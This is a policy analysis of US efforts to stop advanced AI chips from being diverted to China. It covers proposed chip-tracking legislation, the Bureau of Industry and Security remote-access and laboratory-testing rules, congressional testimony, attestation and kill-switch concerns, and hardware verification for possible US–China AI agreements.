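The bill's supporters want to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. As of 23 November, the version the House had passed contained no comparable chip provisions, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. By 3 December, House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval it needed that day.

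Eastland's unnamed sources said that the text had changed little during the negotiations and that the full package could come out within days. The March version is therefore a reasonable guide to what may become law, though the exact wording matters because the bill leaves so much to the regulator. Congress still has to pass the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for about half a century. If the bill became law in December 2026, the department would have until December 2027 to impose its requirement.

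An industry group that includes Nvidia argued that tracking chips was untested and perhaps technically impossible. But Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster, who proposed the bill, that the bill's tracking requirements were technically feasible, according to an MIT Technology Review report summarised by Newsroom America. Nvidia's own requirement for neoclouds also weakens the group's argument, at least for newer chips. However, a company can offer a tracking tool without knowing whether it works against a determined smuggler.

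The defence package would also include the AI Overwatch Act, which would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. If the act passed, an inspector who found a Blackwell chip in Shanghai could be fairly sure that something was wrong, but couldn't conclude the same from finding an H200.

### The rule on remote access

Since 19 November 2026, BIS has required a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world, including those outside China, if the sender knows that the site will provide enough computing power to certain foreign companies. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or 21 other countries under American arms embargoes.

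The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a score based on how many operations a chip can perform per second and the precision of those operations. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, says this equals about 750 H100s or H200s. At the H100's top speed, 750 chips would take about five months to reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so a customer just under the TPP threshold could still train a large model, given enough time.

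The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones that share computing resources or workloads. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of four unconnected operators, 2,800 in total, and use them for separate jobs without any operator exceeding the limit. If the company spread one job across all four sites, they might count as linked, but each operator would first have to learn about the others.

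The rule can also apply after delivery. Suppose a Malaysian data centre bought its chips for local customers and now wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. The data centre needs permission from BIS even though no chip will move. Operators that were already serving such companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the rule's start date, to get a licence.

BIS relies on documents from "know your customer" checks to identify the customers. According to National Law Review, BIS expects exporters to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether a company from China or another listed country indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping. The exporter can therefore withhold the shipment, which is leverage that a failed remote check doesn't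 provide on its own.

Remote checks could still help enforce the rule, because a count of an operator's chips shows the most computing power it could rent out. An unlinked operator with 600 H100s can't exceed the threshold, whoever its customers are. For an operator with 5,000, BIS could compare the number of chips that respond with the chip-hours billed to customers. If the bills accounted for only 4,000 chips, the operator would have to explain what the other 1,000 were doing. The front company in Singapore would pass this test as long as it paid its bills under its own name.

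Location checks are more relevant to another part of the rule, the licence requirement for chips bound for Malaysia and four other countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that chips bound for the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, unless the transaction involves only approved companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that when American-owned buyers in the five countries use their exemption, the exporter or seller must report the transaction. If those reports identified individual chips, BIS could use them to start a chip registry.

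BIS may also face a legal challenge. It used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside its regulations because the provider doesn't ship anything to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it clearer authority, which suggests it once doubted whether existing law was enough. The House has passed that bill, and the AI Overwatch Act also has provisions on remote access, so Congress may settle the matter before a court does. In the meantime the rule is in force, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

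### A laboratory test before export

In January 2026, BIS added a physical check for chips that may lawfully go to China. Until then, its default was to refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Under the new rule, published on 15 January (Federal Register, 2026), it considers applications case by case if the chip is below set limits on processing performance and memory speed and the exporter meets a list of conditions.

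One condition is that an independent laboratory in the United States must test every shipment before it leaves. The laboratory checks that the chips' processing performance, memory capacity, memory speed and connection speed are no higher than the application states. It must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. BIS can withdraw its approval of a laboratory at any time.

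The laboratory may test a sample, which it selects itself. The rule doesn't set the sample size, which largely determines what the test can detect. If an exporter hides 50 overpowered chips in a shipment of 1,000, a laboratory that tests 20 chips at random has about a 65% chance of picking at least one of the 50. It would have to test 57 for a 95% chance. If every chip were overpowered, one test would be enough, so sampling works better against a false product description than against a few hidden chips.

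The test establishes only what a chip can do. To address where the chip goes next, the exporter has to describe the buyer's physical security and customer-screening procedures, list any remote users in China and seven other places, and confirm that the chips aren't for military use. BIS has committed to routinely verifying relevant parts of these statements by whatever methods it considers appropriate. The rule doesn't require a remote check after delivery.

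The laboratory visit would be a good opportunity to prepare for remote checks. Staff already have the chips in front of them, in a building the buyer doesn't control, so they could record each chip's identifier and certificate, or enrol a hardware fingerprint. They would have to do this for every chip instead of a sample, though, because a registry that listed 57 chips out of 1,000 would be of little use.

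The test may apply to few chips at present. Eastland reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China, although it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips there in the three months to October.

### The Senate hearing of 3 December

Jensen Huang, the only witness at the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on export controls, told Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In October, his company was still calling the known diversion insignificant.

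Huang gave no figure in the reported exchanges, so his answer doesn't help choose between the published estimates. He repeated his denial that Nvidia had knowingly sold restricted chips to diverters, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*. His answer and his denial could both be true, because a company can sell to a distributor in good faith and learn nothing about the next buyer, particularly if it asks few questions.

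Lawmakers doubted that Nvidia had asked enough. The company's general counsel, Tim Teter, had testified to two House committees the day before. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs one of them, said afterwards that Nvidia had probably had the controls of a video-game chip maker, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). The session was private, so outsiders can't yet compare Mast's impression with what Teter said.

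Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling* reports that Huang's prepared testimony presented Fleet Intelligence as one of Nvidia's measures against diversion. Press accounts of the hearing don't include any results from the tool, such as the number of missing chips it had found. The committee may be able to ask Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, about this instead. It authorised a subpoena in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

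### What an audit could measure

Nvidia's 100,000 chips and CBO's ten employees measure effort. An auditor who wanted to know whether the measures worked would need different numbers.

| Measure | Results to count | What the count would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet Intelligence requirement | Chips sold to neoclouds, chips that give signed replies, and missing chips that someone then traced | Diversion through resellers and other exempt buyers |
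| Chip Security Act | Diversions and false alarms from each mechanism | Diversions that no mechanism detected |
| Remote-access rule | Customers whose real owners differ from those on file | Front companies with convincing papers |
| Laboratory test | Shipments with chips above the stated limits | Anything that happens after export |

A recent case could serve as a first test. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports that Bloomberg found Nvidia Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre, and that the server maker Gigabyte confirmed shipping the servers to a customer in Malaysia. An auditor could ask whether that customer had ever enrolled the chips in Fleet Intelligence. If it had, Nvidia's records should show when the replies stopped or the delays changed, and whether anyone acted on it. If it hadn't, the auditor should ask whether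 Nvidia's new requirement would have applied to that customer.

One case can't show how often the system fails, and cases that reach the press aren't typical. A cooperative owner could move 50 chips to another country, with BIS's permission but without telling the staff who monitor the replies. The auditor would then measure how long the staff took to notice the move. This would test the staff as well as the software, which seems wise given BIS's own backlog of unfinished checks.

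To find out how many diverters pass the remote check, BIS would have to visit sites that have passed it. If officers visited 100 such sites at random and found every chip in place, BIS could be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the sites that passed were hiding a diversion, assuming the officers weren't fooled by dummy servers. Those 100 visits would equal about 5% of the checks BIS completed in fiscal 2025.

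## Must buyers and rival governments trust the chip maker?

Nvidia certifies the keys in its chips, publishes the reference values and runs the service that returns a pass or fail. In the standard arrangement, adding Intel's Trust Authority as a second verifier still leaves Nvidia to judge the AI chip. Intel judges only the server's CPU, although Intel (2026) describes the two services as independent verifiers. It forwards the AI chip's evidence to Nvidia and includes Nvidia's verdict in its own signed result. If Nvidia's service is down, Intel issues no result.

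A regulator has to trust Nvidia not to approve a chip that has gone to China. A buyer has to trust Nvidia not to reject a chip that is where it should be, and not to collect more data or have more control than it admits. A government that sees the United States as a rival has both worries.

Trust in Nvidia is limited even in Washington. At the December hearing, Tim Scott asked whether such companies could handle America's most sensitive technology without "perpetual oversight", according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said Huang had lied when he claimed that every one of Megaspeed's chips had been counted, because some were reportedly turning up in Shanghai. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing. Even if Warren is right about the chips, Huang's count could have been correct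 on the day and wrong a month later, but outsiders can't tell because Nvidia did the counting.

BIS could remove much of this conflict of interest by judging the evidence itself. Nvidia has little opportunity to cheat for a particular buyer when it puts the key into a chip at the factory, because the chip hasn't reached a customer yet. But when Nvidia judges the evidence later, it may know whose chip it is and how much that customer spends. If BIS chose the nonces and compared the results on its own computers, Nvidia couldn't quietly overlook a missing chip. Nvidia would still supply the reference values and certificate statuses, but if it gave BIS different data from everyone else, someone might notice.

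### Is the technology ready?

In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), Semiconductor Industry Association president John Neuffer opposed "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". He warned that rushing costly and unproven features into law could damage global trust in American chips.

CAIS Action Fund points out that Nvidia itself has called location checks feasible. It considers the industry's position circular, because trade groups oppose requiring the technology's deployment and then cite the lack of deployment as a reason to doubt the technology.

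Nvidia's own tool makes it hard to call remote attestation infeasible on newer chips, but "untested" is still fair without a published trial against a skilled adversary. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) suggests that the government offer a public prize for finding flaws in the hardware security of today's AI chips. The prize would cost far less than a failed mandate. The paper also suggests relying on the new mechanisms in easier settings before using them for exports to China.

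The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American policy group, objects that smugglers could easily fake a device's self-reported location. It considers delay-based methods complex and often unreliable for finding a precise position. The usual reply is that export controls only require knowing the country, which Nvidia's servers can estimate from the delay, according to a Reuters report relayed in Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). This works for Kuala Lumpur but not for Hanoi, which is too close to the Chinese border. Knowing the country also doesn't identify a server's owner. The Center gives the example of a server in Singapore that might belong to Google or to a Chinese shell company.

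### Backdoors and kill switches

The Center's more serious worry is that a tool aimed at smugglers could harm lawful owners. American agencies, hospitals and armed forces may use the same chips as a data centre in Malaysia. Hackers who found a flaw in the location check might learn where the most sensitive machines are, or use the check to break in and disable them. Older chips could keep the flaw until they were retired.

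Both the Center and Nvidia cite the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for officials to read messages. An AT&T researcher found a major flaw in it the following year, and only one commercial phone used it. CAIS Action Fund calls the comparison misguided because a location check measures a delay and can't read anyone's data. The check isn't meant to read data, but the Center is worried about mistakes in its software, which can occur in any program that answers messages from outside.

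Nvidia responds that its monitoring agent is open source, only reads data and can't change how a chip works. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* distinguishes optional software under the user's control from a switch built into the hardware. It compares building in such a switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

Customers can read the agent's source code to see what it collects and where it sends the data, but they can't inspect the rest of the system. Nvidia's installation guide requires a monitoring package whose name ends in "proprietary", and installing the software requires full administrator rights on the machine. Gu and colleagues found that most of the attestation system is closed to inspection, and customers see only the results of Nvidia's cloud service. Customers therefore can't confirm from the agent's code that the chip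 has no kill switch.

Nvidia's closed firmware would be there with or without a location check, so the check gives buyers no new reason to suspect that Nvidia has hidden something in it. The check does add a regular connection to an outside server and another program with access to the machine. A cautious owner could reduce the added risk by routing the exchange through a separate computer that passes on only the nonce and the signed reply, although this would add some delay.

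Nvidia's description of the current tool doesn't suggest that it can disable a chip. But American researchers have proposed chips that governments or makers could disable. CNAS describes an "operating license" that the maker or a regulator would have to renew periodically to keep the chip working, and says an early version could arrive as a firmware update. O'Gara and colleagues mention deactivating chips that turn up in countries under export controls. CAIS Action Fund says the Chip Security Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes only bars reading the bill as requiring them. A foreign buyer who plans to use a chip for five years has to consider what the United States might demand in that time.

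Users also have less control now that Nvidia requires neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool. Before that, new cloud partners in South-East Asia already had to enrol to get official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips, according to Tom's Hardware. A company that wants Nvidia's chips may feel it has little choice but to enrol.

### Privacy and lost customers

CAIS Action Fund argues that knowing a chip's location to within 50 miles would add little privacy risk, because chip operators already track each chip's power use and temperature, which can reveal when a company is training a model. It also says companies would hold the location data and tell the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

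This reply works better for an American customer than for a foreign one. A Malaysian ministry may not see much difference between sending data to the US government and sending it to an American company that the US government can question. The comparison with existing data also assumes that the customer was happy to share that data. A regulator could answer most of this objection by asking only for the signed identity and the delay, and leaving power, temperature and workload data with the operator. The regulator could still estimate how many chips each company had and where they were, which some companies would prefer to keep secret.

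Exporters fear that customers will buy from someone else. Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, predicts in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that Chinese companies would advertise their products as "tracking-free". Flynn thinks allies' worries about American technology are unfounded, but that a government mandate would make them worse, especially if it covered what customers run on their chips. He would rather give BIS more money and staff.

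Supporters of tracking reply that the alternative is to restrict sales to whole countries. If the US government can't tell which Malaysian buyers divert chips, it may refuse licences to honest ones too. Six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology have told Congress that the bill would make American chipmakers more competitive (*Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, Perlo 2026). These companies would probably gain business from the bill, so their opinion deserves about as much caution as the chipmakers'.

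Whether the supporters are right depends on what buyers get in return. A Malaysian company might accept tracking if it led to a faster licence or removed the need for one. The November 2026 rule offers neither, so for now the company may have to accept tracking and still apply for a licence. That strengthens Flynn's argument, though buyers would still need a rival chip good enough to switch to.

### China's response

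China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, demanded documents from Nvidia in 2025 about an alleged backdoor in its H20 chip, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. Nvidia denied that the backdoor existed. TRT World reports that the regulator also asked whether location features could give the United States access to secure systems.

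Neither the accusation nor Nvidia's denial proves whether the H20 has a backdoor, but the proposals to deactivate diverted chips make the fear understandable. China would have reasons to object even if its officials believed Nvidia. Replies from lawful chips would show an American company where much of China's computing power was, and replies from smuggled chips would expose their owners.

Nvidia has recommended independent security validation in a blog post, and it could invite Chinese experts to examine its designs and firmware. The experts would then have to confirm that the chips in Chinese data centres matched the designs they had seen. American experts would have the same problem with Huawei's chips.

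### Agreements between rivals

Suppose the United States and China agree not to train models above a certain size. Each would need evidence about the other's data centres. If American laboratories use Nvidia chips and Chinese ones use Huawei chips, attestation would require China to rely on Nvidia's keys and the United States to rely on Huawei's. Either government could order its own chip maker to falsify the evidence.

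Even if both sides used Nvidia chips, China would still depend on an American company for evidence about American laboratories, and would worry about hidden functions in the chips in its own data centres. The United States would worry that Chinese engineers had extracted the keys from chips in their possession.

Trusting the chip maker is less of a problem for export control, because Nvidia is a US company and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can punish it for lying. A rival government has less assurance, because the government that could punish the maker may have told it to lie.

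Each country, and perhaps a neutral body, could instead run its own verifier with its own nonces and landmark servers. No single organisation could then make up the result or ignore a missing reply. But if Nvidia certified a false key, every verifier that relied on Nvidia's root certificate would accept it, so adding verifiers would not protect against a dishonest chip maker.

A hardware fingerprint does not rely on the chip maker's keys, but inspectors from both countries would have to visit each chip to record its fingerprint. Nobody has shown that a government couldn't simulate that fingerprint.

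The most ambitious alternative is to put a separate security processor beside each AI chip, as in the FlexHEG proposal. All instructions and data would pass through this processor, which would sign the reports. Its makers could use a public design, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the proposal recommends two open-source ones, OpenTitan and Caliptra. Neither country would then have to trust Nvidia's or Huawei's keys, as long as the AI chip could communicate only through the security processor.

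Both countries could read a public design, but they would still need to check that the factory had followed it. Each could pick finished processors at random and take them apart. If the other side had altered 1% of 10,000 processors, a country would need to sample 294 to have a 95% chance of picking an altered one, as in the example of the diverted chips. Destroying 294 small processors would be affordable, but the examiners might miss a very small alteration.

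The security processor would also see training data and model weights, so each country would want to be sure that the processor sent out only the agreed answers. If the processor failed, the AI chip beside it would have to stop or run unmonitored. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, nobody has published how much the arrangement would slow an AI chip.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the enclosure should be tamper-evident, a standard it compares to the IAEA's, rather than impossible to open. CNAS agrees that tamper evidence could be enough if inspectors sometimes examine the hardware. This is a more realistic goal, but countries still have to let each other's inspectors in.

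### Starting with inspectors

If inspectors have to come anyway, an agreement could begin with physical inspections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says these could start immediately, with inspectors counting the chips in declared data centres and installing cameras to check that the chips stay there. It also recommends interviews and whistleblower protection, which could help uncover undeclared sites and, like the inspections, don't depend on a chip maker's keys.

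Inspectors could also limit what the chips can do by controlling their connections. The paper's example is a group of 128 chips with fast links inside the group and a very slow link to the outside. The slow link would hinder several groups from training one large model together, because they would have to exchange updates about as large as the model itself. Each group could still answer users' questions, since that only requires sending out text.

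Suppose a model has 100 billion weights of two bytes each, so one full update is 200 gigabytes. Sending it over a link that carries one megabyte per second would take more than two days, and training needs many thousands of updates. If each of the 128 chips produced 1,000 words or parts of words per second, at about four bytes each, their combined output would need only about half a megabyte per second. The link would therefore make joint training almost impossible while hardly affecting the chatbot.

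Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code or weights, which makes this less intrusive than many other methods. According to the paper, it would need only minor changes to existing technology. A country could still compress the updates or use training methods that exchange fewer of them, so the limit would need a margin and regular review. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden connections.

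Attestation could still help inspectors decide where to look first, but neither side should reduce its random visits much based on replies signed with the other side's keys.

### How long trusted hardware would take

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* assessed 20 mechanisms and concluded that those most useful for treaties were the least developed. It also cited a judgement that on-chip mechanisms had no working prototypes. The published estimates of development time therefore rest mostly on expert opinion.

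| Estimate | What it covers | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months to 4 years (CNAS) | Adding strong enough security to new AI chips | CNAS's view that current chips have some of the parts and that leading firms could extend them |
| A further 4 years (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*) | Getting enough of the new chips into use | The same CNAS study |
| Less than 2 years (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*) | Designing and testing one version of FlexHEG, which owners could add to existing chips | Published research and conversations with experts |

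The first estimate assumes that leading chip companies work hard on the problem. CNAS warned that hardware security would be the main technical challenge and that development and deployment would most likely take years. If companies started in January 2027, its estimate would put the first secure chips between mid-2028 and early 2031, and enough of them in use between mid-2032 and early 2035.

Adding a security processor to existing chips could be faster because nobody would have to wait for new chips to replace old ones. But the two-year estimate covers only design and testing. The countries would then have to manufacture the processors under each other's supervision and install them in thousands of servers, perhaps with inspectors from both sides present.

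CNAS considers it an advantage that only a few allied countries make the most advanced chips, because only they would have to agree on new security features. That would help with export controls. But China would be unlikely to trust security hardware that the United States and its allies designed without it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also expects chip manufacturing to become less concentrated over time. If the United States wants China to accept the hardware later, it probably has to involve Chinese engineers before the design is finished.
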